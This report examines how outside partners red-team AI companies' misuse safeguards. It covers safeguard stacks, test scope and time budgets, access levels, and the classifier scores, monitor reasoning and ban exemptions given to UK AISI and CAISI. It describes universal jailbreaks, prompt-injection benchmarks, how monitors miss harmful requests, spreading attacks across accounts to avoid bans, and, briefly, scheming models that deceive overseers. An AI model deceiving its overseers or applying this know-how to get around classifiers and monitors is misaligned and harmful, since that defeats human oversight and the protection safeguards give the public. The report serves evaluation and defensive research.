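# Red-teaming of commercial AI safeguards by outside partners: scope, independence and the flow of findings to government evaluators

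## What safeguards are and who tests them from outside

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI models that write software, answer questions about chemistry and biology, and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of that ability would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, so the companies add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model or product from helping with serious harm. Safeguards fail, often in ways their designers did not foresee, so the companies also agree to let outsiders attack them, hoping to find weaknesses before criminals do. These outsiders include government institutes, nonprofit research groups, security firms and members of the public competing for prizes.

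This work is usually called red-teaming, after military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Most of it concerns closed models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) the company keeps private. Customers can use a closed model only through the company's app, website or programming interface, so the company can put checks around the model, watch how people use it and cut off those who abuse it. Publishing the weights gives up most of this control, since anyone can then run the model on their own machines and alter it. The company behind a closed model also decides who may test its checks, and on what terms.

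### The safeguard stack

The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, defines misuse safeguards in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as technical interventions by developers "to prevent users eliciting harmful information or actions from models". Most products have several, which together make up the product's safeguard stack. To follow one request through these layers, suppose that a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent.

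In many products, an input classifier checks the user's message first. The classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that judges whether the message belongs to a forbidden category, and it can block the message or flag it and let it pass. Messages that aren't blocked go to the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse such requests. In refusal training, the developer gives the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining. This makes refusal very likely but not certain, so a model that nearly always refuses a question may still answer it occasionally.

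If the model begins to answer, an output classifier reads the reply, in some products while the model is still writing, and cuts it off if the text looks dangerous. Monitoring is slower. Automated systems and human reviewers search records of past use for patterns that no single exchange would reveal, such as a customer returning to the same forbidden subject over several weeks. The company can then close the account. A ban can't take back an answer already given, but it makes searching for weaknesses harder, because a person who needs a hundred attempts may lose the account after ten.

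A tester who gets a forbidden answer out of the bare model has therefore tested its refusal training but not the classifiers. A result for one product also does not carry over to another that runs on the same model. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes an AI model, the trained neural network with its weights, from an AI system, which builds that model into something larger. The same model may have strict classifiers in a public chatbot and looser ones in a service for approved laboratories.

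Developers cannot set every layer to its strictest setting, because a classifier that stops more poisoners will also stop more nurses and chemistry students. Account enforcement, the outermost layer, also affects legitimate users. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers for the Mozilla Foundation and found that companies enforcing their terms of service may suspend or close the accounts of researchers who are evaluating or red-teaming a model. Few of the companies had an adequate appeals process. To a company, an honest tester who has not asked permission looks much like an attacker, which is one practical reason for outsiders to seek an agreement first.

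### Red-teaming, capability evaluation and expert probing

A red team tests whether the safeguards hold, while a capability evaluator tests what the model could do without them, for instance whether it could guide a novice through laboratory work with a dangerous virus. Refusals make capability results hard to interpret, because a poor score might mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to share it. Evaluators therefore prefer a helpful-only model, a version the developer has trained to answer every request, including harmful ones.

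Safeguard tests and capability evaluations are hard to interpret without each other. A gap in a model's biological safeguards is dangerous if the model could give a weapon-maker substantial help, but only embarrassing if it could give none. The worst case is a highly capable model with a universal jailbreak, one reusable attack that defeats the safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain. A red team that extracts an answer must also judge whether it would be useful to a criminal, which is again a question about capability.

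*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, which OpenAI published in November 2025, divides outside assessment more finely into three types. In independent evaluations, outside groups apply their own methods to a capability such as hacking or virology. In methodology reviews, they check OpenAI's own experiments. In subject-matter expert probing, experts work with the model and report through structured surveys. OpenAI treats red-teaming as a separate activity, meant to "granularly stress test safeguards" and to supply data for building new evaluations.

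The expert probing of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 tested the models' capabilities rather than their safeguards. OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model, which did not refuse their requests, and asked them to work through their own biological scenarios from start to finish. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice, and noted where it gave real step-by-step help and where it only summarized. Their scores help show how much harm a safeguard failure might do, but not whether a member of the public could get the same help from the released product.

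OpenAI used methodology review where outsiders could not practicably run the test themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with public weights, it retrained the model adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the computing power and skill to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI had outside assessors examine its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

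One team may test both a model's safeguards and its underlying capabilities. The groups that tested GPT-5 for cybersecurity and biological risks had versions with the safeguards on and versions with them off. OpenAI said the purpose was to assess the underlying capabilities, but comparing the two also gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards block.

### Who counts as a third party

Auditors classify tests by the tester's relationship to the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, uses a strict version of this scheme. Developers carry out first-party audits of their own systems, their contractors carry out second-party audits, and only organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer can carry out third-party audits.

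Other writers put the boundaries elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) (2024)

One paper calls an outsider hired by the company an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for those the company did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and nonprofits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses "third-party" for ostensibly independent parties engaged specifically to conduct an audit, but cautions that a consultant may not provide external oversight if the company pays them. Harrington and Vermeulen classify by permission instead of payment, so they treat research that the developer authorises and facilitates as second-party work.

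Under a strict definition, most of what AI companies call third-party testing is contracted testing. OpenAI's released contract excerpts use the term "Supplier" for the assessor. Its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish about their assessments. It offers all of them compensation, which some decline, and no payment depends on the result.

Deeper outside tests of a closed model depend more on the company's consent. Before release, outsiders can reach the model only if the company lets them in, and only the company can supply a helpful-only version. After release, anyone can study the product without a contract, but they see only inputs and outputs and risk a ban.

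A finding can still be useful when the tester works under contract to the company. Accountants are also paid by the companies whose books they examine, but public bodies such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States oversee them. AI testers have no comparable overseer so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes closing part of this gap with mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing.

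### The testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is one of the two government institutes that matter most. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it also develops and tests mitigations. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved it in July from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of British government. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament said it focuses on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

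Its American counterpart has had three names. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Documents from before that change call it CAISI, and NIST's website still lists one of them, an assessment of a Chinese model, under the old initials.

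The unit's remit has changed less than its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists a team that red-teams AI agents and separate teams that measure chemical, biological and cyber capabilities. The unit's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

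Both institutes test models and safeguards themselves, and both receive findings from others, which they can pass on to ministers, security agencies and allied governments. Their own testing depends on their skill and on the access that a company grants. They receive outside findings only if someone sends them, and a nonprofit that has signed a developer's confidentiality agreement may not be free to do so.

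Among the nonprofits, FAR.AI red-teams the safeguards on several developers' models, before and after release, and collaborates with UK AISI. METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research are better known for evaluating the models themselves. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete on its own, SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model deceives the people overseeing it. The commercial firms include Irregular, a security company that assessed GPT-5; Gray Swan, which runs public contests in breaking AI models; and Faculty, a British AI company that tests models for developers.

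Bounty hunters report flaws through a company's public programme, usually for a reward. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Anthropic takes reports through the bounty platform HackerOne, OpenAI through the rival platform Bugcrowd, and Google through its own programme. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the paper did not know that the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed. Recipients do not share reports with anyone else by default, so a person who finds a flaw common to several companies' models has to notify each company.

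### From single tests to continuing work

OpenAI says it began giving outside groups early versions of its models with GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. That July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts. The U.S. government arranged its own access through separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced on 29 August 2024. Under the agreements, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after release and work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. It also planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. By 2025, single pre-launch tests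 were giving way to longer engagements in which government teams attacked successive versions of a company's safeguards while its engineers repaired them. In May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Later that year, some outside partners placed staff inside the companies as embedded evaluators.

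## How the scope of a safeguard test is set

Before an outside partner attacks a company's safeguards, the two sides agree on what the partner may attack, which version of the model it will use and how long it will have. These terms limit what anyone can conclude from the result, sometimes more than the testers' skill does. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether a test supports the claim that a model has some ability, that its safeguards hold against a given kind of attack, or that it does better or worse than another model. For claims about safeguards, it also asks them to report which safeguards were on, how they chose their attack, and how much time or how many attempts they had.

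### The layer under attack

The narrowest tests check only whether the main model refuses. OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026 as its most capable public model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with it, gives refusal rates for the model without the classifiers that surround it in the product, and OpenAI notes there that the figures cover only one layer. They are evidence about the refusal training, but not about what a customer could extract from the product. A test of one classifier is similarly limited, because the model may still refuse a message that the classifier misses.

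Testers who attack the full stack can establish whether a harmful answer reaches the user, which is closer to what the public wants to know. But if the attack fails, they may not learn which layer stopped it, and a strong layer can conceal a weak one. The company may also add products after the test. On 29 September, almost four weeks after the launch, OpenAI added to its system card an appendix about dots, a line of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Earlier tests of the model in a chatbot would not cover them.

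Account enforcement is harder to test than the other layers, though OpenAI relies on it in biology. OpenAI reasons that someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single bad answer than about persistent probing, and uses refusals, blocks and bans to wear the person down. To test this, a partner would have to use ordinary accounts and let the company ban them. If the company exempts the testers' accounts so that they can work without interruption, a successful attack shows that the model and classifiers failed, but not that a criminal would have kept an account long enough to benefit. Astra is more complicated to test because OpenAI trained it to refuse more readily when its systems flag a user as potentially high-risk, so two people who send the same request may get different answers.

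### The harm domain and the list of forbidden requests

Tests of a company's biological safeguards don't show whether its safeguards against hacking work. The risks also differ. In cybersecurity, OpenAI expects that a user could carry out a harmful operation by combining individually permissible steps across several sessions or accounts. Testers who score each reply separately could miss this.

Domain labels can also be broader than the evidence behind them. OpenAI treats biological and chemical risk as one category. It prioritises biological capability tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses those tests as indicators for the whole category. Readers interested in chemical weapons should therefore check whether the testers tried any chemical requests.

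Within a domain, someone has to decide which requests the model should refuse. When UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, it used requests that OpenAI supplied. Its experts found a universal jailbreak that, according to OpenAI, drew out forbidden content across those requests. Because the requests came from OpenAI, the company could hardly argue that the model should have answered them. Had the attack failed, using OpenAI's requests would have been a weakness of the test, because a clean result would have shown that the safeguards enforced OpenAI's rules, but not whether those rules had gaps.

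A partner that uses its own definitions can find such gaps, but this leads to arguments about where the line belongs. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the nonprofit SecureBio, describes a test of another OpenAI model with BioTIER, a set of biology prompts that are benign, high-risk, or dual-use, meaning useful to both honest researchers and attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. Some of that shortfall may come from weak safeguards and some from requests that OpenAI deliberately allows, and the refusal rate alone cannot separate the two. SecureBio also reported that the model answered 99% of the benign prompts correctly. The refusal rate would mean little without this figure, since a model that refused everything would score 100%.

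### What counts as a success

A red team can count a single harmful reply as a success, or it can require a universal jailbreak. A single harmful reply is easier to get, but it shows only that the safeguards sometimes fail. An attacker who needs dozens of consistent answers may still be unable to get them.

The number of attempts matters as much as the bar. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of drawing out a harmful answer, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that gives a harmful answer in one of every hundred attempts, on average, will usually pass a single trial, but someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI accordingly gives the attacker *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them.

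Gray Swan's test of Astra also allowed repeated attempts. The company measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. On a benchmark of 1,810 curated attacks, it estimated that attackers with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures support a comparison of the two models at the same number of attempts, but they do not estimate how likely Astra is to resist a determined attacker, who would try more than 15 times.

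When testers find no universal jailbreak, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they looked. If discoveries come at random at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. A team that searches for 40 hours and finds nothing can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only an average search time shorter than about 13 hours. Equally skilled teams might still need only 15 hours on average, and this team might have been unlucky. Real attackers also differ in skill and can share what they find, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests.

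OpenAI argues that testers should use the strongest credible attack for the kind of adversary they are considering, within a stated budget. Passing a test limited to simple prompting shows only that the safeguards resist simple prompting, while a test with a larger budget than the adversary could have exaggerates the danger. The budget should therefore be reported with the result.

OpenAI's clearest numerical example of how a test's budget affects its result comes from a capability test, but the same reasoning applies to safeguard tests. When UK AISI raised the budget on simulated cyber-attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. In such cases, OpenAI advises describing the score as performance under that budget rather than as the model's maximum.

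### Prototype or released system

Companies save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Outside partners who test before launch usually get one or more checkpoints, and the version released to the public may differ slightly. SecureBio, a nonprofit, had access to several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported mainly on the one that OpenAI described as representative of the launch version, a description SecureBio had to take on trust.

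Differences between the tested and released systems can matter even when the model stays the same. While UK AISI was testing whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning, the interface did not consistently return summaries of that reasoning, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. The institute warned that monitoring based on the summaries could be less effective if the problem continued after release, but it could not tell from a pre-release test whether the problem would continue.

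Pre-release tests may also leave out the safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit, had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, which suits a capability test. OpenAI also switched them off for the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, and SecureBio ran its BioTIER test of that model's safeguards only after OpenAI had released it to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June. The pre-release results therefore covered the model's knowledge but gave almost no evidence of how well the finished product's safeguards worked. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI provided two versions with safeguards alongside the less protected ones, so SecureBio could examine refusals as well as ability.

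Testing before launch gives the company a chance to postpone the release or fix a weakness before outsiders can exploit it. After launch, testers can examine the system customers use, but attackers have it too, and the company can change its classifiers the following week. During a limited release, testers can examine a working product while it has few users.

### The AEF-1 standard and the time testers get

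The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets what it calls minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. The standard includes questions for the evaluator to answer about test conditions and conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, groups its own commitments under five of the standard's aims: evaluators should obtain enough access and resources, limit conflicts of interest, keep control of their analysis, describe their methods and results openly, and protect sensitive information. SecureBio asks for versions as close as possible to the product that will launch, including its safeguards, and also for versions without safeguards. It discloses which versions it received and how long it had them.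 If it considers its access insufficient to judge a risk, it says so in its public report and describes the likely effect on its conclusions.

AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio's disclosure on OpenAI's Astra model describes a much shorter one. NPR reported that the two organisations had agreed on five business days before the public release, and that SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. SecureBio then received only "4 business days (6 calendar days)", a fifth of AEF-1's figure. The model was probably GPT-6 Astra, since that model's system card describes a SecureBio evaluation before release.

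A short testing window weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. In those few days, Astra reached the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two versions of its virology test, 57.8% and 57.7%, and more time is unlikely to have made those findings less worrying. Reassuring results are harder to interpret. Astra scored 61.6% on a test of specialist biological knowledge where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 67.6%. Astra may have been weaker there, or SecureBio may have lacked the time to draw out its best performance. Similarly, a jailbreak found on the first morning of a safeguard test is a valid finding however short the test, but finding none in four days is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

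Other testers work under similar limits. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test models before release. That is well short of 20 business days, even if he meant business days. UK AISI, which has a much larger staff, did not finish its tests of how well people could monitor Astra on longer, multi-step tasks, and told OpenAI that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

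Governments have started to advise evaluators on working within such limits. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers how third-party evaluators should set objectives and choose tests. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. The AI Security Institute has highlighted the document's advice on what to put first when time and access are short.

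### Why the windows are short

The scope of a safeguard test probably depends partly on the order in which companies build things. The version most worth testing, the launch candidate with its safeguards attached, exists only near the end of development. A partner who starts earlier gets more time but tests a version less like the one that will be released. Outside tests also take up the time of company staff, who have to arrange secure access and answer questions. For Astra, OpenAI was dealing with at least four outside testers: SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and UK AISI.

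Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR more bluntly that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Both explanations can be true, because the final version arrives late for engineering reasons but the company still decides how soon afterwards to launch it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, so a company that wanted to give outsiders 20 business days could presumably delay a launch too.

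Companies could promise a minimum testing window in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to establish what each company has committed to do. These commitments matter legally because lawmakers increasingly build the frameworks into reporting requirements.

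The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, treats outside testing as optional. It describes a company's internal teams assessing a model's capabilities and then its mitigations, with outside assessors supporting either stage "where appropriate". A law that holds a company to its own framework therefore secures an outside test of the safeguards, or adequate time for one, only if the company has committed to it in that framework.

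## What access to closed models outside testers need

Even with a month to work, a tester can learn little about a company's safeguards if it gets only the access a paying customer gets. OpenAI's default is close to that. The company offers outside assessors models that are public or ready for release, and adds deeper access, such as a helpful-only model or confidential information, when it thinks a test requires it. Testers and companies therefore have to negotiate access, and until recently they had no shared vocabulary for it.

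### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, a tester sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals or a limited ability to alter it. White-box access includes all of the model's internals.

At each step of writing a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next, and converts the scores into probabilities. A grey-box tester may see the logits or the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities). A white-box tester can read and change all of these, as well as the model's activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a text, and gradients show how a small change to the model or its input would alter the result.

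Access to log-probabilities can reduce the number of attempts testers need to measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request once in a hundred attempts. The standard error of a rate *p* estimated from *n* attempts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so a black-box tester needs about 2,500 attempts to measure that 1% rate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If the first word or two of the reply reveals whether the model is refusing, a grey-box tester can read the probability almost directly from the log-probabilities. The advantage shrinks for long answers, because a model can word the same harmful answer in too many ways for a tester to add up all their probabilities.

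Researchers draw the boundaries between the three kinds of access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count access to a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as black-box. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, borrow the same scheme but count it as grey-box. A list of what the testers could see is therefore more informative than the label "black-box".

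### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but it covers safeguards too. It distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and time.

At the shallowest level, evaluators have no access before release and can test only the commercial product. Black-box access before release can give testers far more than customers get, including several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought and the ability to switch classifiers off. Grey-box access adds logits and log-probabilities, control over how the model chooses among likely tokens, some activations, and the classifiers' responses. It also lets testers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. White-box access adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective the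 tester specifies, and direct access to the classifiers, so that testers can examine them separately from the model.

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a company might share into four kinds and grade each by depth.

| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded sources, dual-use topics included, areas covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Proportion of dual-use material, estimate of how much got past the filters | Detailed composition, methods of selection, controlled searches of the data |
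| Deployment | The model's standing instructions, tools and permissions | Non-public tool and data configurations, sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal evaluations | Company statements about its own results | Methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals | Full reports, red-teaming transcripts, analyses of how well safeguards work |
| Safety mitigations | List of safeguards, known vulnerabilities, types of incident tracked | Classifier error rates and thresholds, design of filters and monitors | Direct access to classifiers, refusal-training data, rules on employee access |

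The columns differ in how much a tester can check. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is information at the minimal grade, because METR could not judge from it whether the internal tests were any good.

Evaluators with one to three weeks of access can usually find only obvious weaknesses, using tools they already have. If they have 20 business days or more, they can build tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and run them again. Short testing periods have been common. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

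Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, since testers learn more from each sample when they can see log-probabilities. But extra documents help little if a team has no time to read them, and the more powerful tools take longer to use. Some kinds of access have no substitute. For example, a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, is very hard to find by questioning a model, even for a tester who has the entire training dataset.

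Charnock and colleagues combine these dimensions into three access levels. AL1 gives testers black-box access and minimal information, and may suit a minor update or a new model that poses little systemic risk. AL2 gives grey-box access and substantial information, and may suit a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information, and may suit a step-change in capability where the release decision depends on the results, or cases where privacy-preserving tools make this access safe. They believe the levels correspond to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which does not specify what the term means.

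AL1 is labelled "minimal information", but for safeguards it includes classifier performance figures and the design of filters, which count as substantial under the taxonomy. Even the lowest level would therefore give a red team a good deal to work with. AL1 and AL2 require at least 20 business days and AL3 requires more, so SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model fell short of every level.

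White-box testing of closed models had little track record when the taxonomy appeared in January 2026. Charnock and colleagues, working from public information, found no case of an outside evaluator piloting it, though they wrote before companies took in embedded evaluators later that year. The evidence that white-box testing uncovers more comes from models with public weights.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic opened to government testers in 2025

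The fullest public record of privileged access to safeguards dates from 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with government testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers UK AISI's attacks, begun in May 2025, on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers both institutes' tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. The details come from the companies, but UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

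Both companies gave testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards so they could look for flaws before attackers did. Attackers face only the released version, so a successful attack on a prototype is weak evidence about the product until someone repeats it on that version. That repeat test is not always possible. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied kept the institute from checking the final set-up, as OpenAI reported in the model's system card.

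The testers could also work at several levels of protection. Anthropic provided models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, and OpenAI switched off chosen safeguards and built custom configurations in response to UK AISI's results. Suppose refusal training lets one attempt in 20 through, the output classifier misses one harmful answer in 50, and the two fail independently. Then one attempt in 1,000 gets past both. A tester who can only attack both layers together would see hundreds of attempts fail without learning much about either layer, while one who can isolate the layers could estimate both rates from a few hundred attempts at each. Real layers are unlikely to be independent, since a disguise that fools the model may also fool the classifier, so someone still has to test them together. Outside attackers face only the combined safeguards, although they might be able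 to practise on a less protected product built on the same model.

Both companies gave testers helpful-only versions of their models, which criminals cannot ordinarily get. Testers can compare an answer they extracted from the safeguarded model with the one the helpful-only version gives freely, and Anthropic says that this made the scoring of harmful outputs more precise. Without the comparison, a tester may count a vague or garbled reply as a serious breach. Because helpful-only versions do not refuse requests, anything still blocked must have been blocked by another safeguard. For capability tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI later gave both institutes a launch version and one with reduced refusals on cyber requests, and CAISI's experts used the second when the first refused to help.

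Anthropic gave the testers direct access to classifier scores, which show how close each decision was. Ordinary users learn only whether a message got through. Without the scores, a tester could not distinguish a classifier that blocks messages by a wide margin from one that barely blocks them. Anthropic says the scores let testers refine their attacks and better target their exploration. An attacker has to make many more attempts to infer the same information, and each attempt may draw attention.

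OpenAI gave testers a more unusual kind of access, which real attackers don't have, by letting them read the chain of thought of its safety monitors. These monitors are reasoning models that judge whether a conversation breaks the rules, and their written reasoning can show why they missed something. A monitor may have misunderstood the request, which calls for more training, or understood it and wrongly decided that the policy allowed it, which may call for a clearer policy. Testers without this access know that the monitor failed but have to guess why. The written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove a model's decision, so it is better treated as a lead than as proof.

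A red team also needs to know what the company was trying to block. OpenAI shared its internal guidance on biological misuse. Anthropic shared detailed content policies, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. With these documents, testers can tell whether a safeguard failed or was meant to let a request through. They could not tell this from SecureBio's refusal rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can get a rough idea of the limits from a published usage policy and learn more by probing. They need the details less than testers do because they care only whether the answer is useful.

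Documents about the design of the safeguards save testers a lot of time. Anthropic supplied architecture details, internal safeguards reports and a record of known vulnerabilities, and says this kept the teams from "searching blindly for weaknesses". OpenAI also shared design details, which UK AISI used in building its attacks. Testers who know the path a message takes through the system can look for places where nothing checks it. Without the documents, they might miss those places or spend a week rediscovering a flaw the company had already recorded. Attackers can learn some of the design from public documents, but the known vulnerabilities stay private. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a fast classifier that picks out cybersecurity content and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which can block the reply.

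Finally, OpenAI turned off account bans for UK AISI. Otherwise, the team would have spent much of its time replacing accounts and might have missed weaknesses that take hundreds of attempts to find. Without bans, however, the test didn't cover the enforcement that criminals face, though patient or well-funded ones can open new accounts.

### Weakness found and effort required

OpenAI itself says that real attackers would not have the monitor's reasoning, the design details or an exemption from bans, and that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for them to discover. Privileged testing therefore gives strong evidence that a weakness exists but poor evidence of how much effort an outsider would need to find and use it, so each result needs to be assessed separately on both questions.

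OpenAI reports that, towards the end of the work, universal attacks on the full stack took sophisticated techniques, and that UK AISI triggered a large number of moderation flags while developing them. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably have allowed it to detect and eventually ban a malicious person doing the same. That inference is reasonable, but nobody observed this happening because bans were turned off. It also assumes that the flags would have accumulated against one identifiable user. Someone who spread the work over many accounts would have been harder to detect, and the test could not measure how much harder.

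To measure directly how hard an attack is, testers would have to repeat it from ordinary accounts with bans active and record the hours spent, the flags raised and the accounts lost. Testers who already know the attack would measure only how hard it is to use, so the company would need another team, without the confidential information, to measure how hard it is to discover.

It matters both how hard a universal jailbreak is to find and how hard it is to reuse, because it has to be discovered only once. Suppose that finding one takes 200 flagged attempts and that an account is banned after ten flags. The discoverer loses 20 accounts, which might deter most people. If the discoverer then posts the jailbreak online, the difficulty of finding it no longer protects the public, because a thousand others can copy it and may lose no accounts until the company blocks it.

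Privileged testing can also make an attack look harder than it is. A few experts working for some weeks are less varied than a product's millions of users, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the most dangerous strategies might come to light only after release, when many different adversaries probe the system. Real attackers could therefore take more or less time than UK AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5. A novice would probably need much longer, while someone who had recently broken a similar model might need less. The six-hour figure does support the conclusion that the safeguards, as tested, would not have delayed a skilled team for long.

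Trends in effort can be more informative than single figures if the testers' access stays the same. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, UK AISI's red team initially needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak and later needed longer, although every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way. If the institute's access deepened over the same period, as the companies' accounts suggest, protection against outsiders may have improved by more than the increase in time suggests.

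Readers can make these adjustments only if the report lists what access the testers had. OpenAI's playbook covers the safeguards and the budget, but it doesn't name the confidential information or internal signals testers could use. If two teams each reported breaking a safeguard in six hours, the result would be much more alarming from a team with only a customer account than from one with classifier scores and design documents.

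### What testers can establish from outside

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside assessments still rely on public products and public information. This helps testers measure attacker effort, because they spend the same hours and face the same bans as a criminal would. If an ordinary account receives a harmful answer, the company cannot attribute it to special access. Testers can also send the same requests to several companies' products and compare refusal rates. Without a contract, they don't need any company's approval to publish.

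Black-box testers have much more trouble with negative results. A model can receive a vast number of inputs, and testers try only a tiny fraction, chosen according to their own habits. Hurel and colleagues list this bias among the main shortfalls of black-box work and warn that analysts who don't know a system's design may misidentify what caused a given output. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks and backdoors. Rate limits on commercial products can also leave testers with too few results for statistical confidence.

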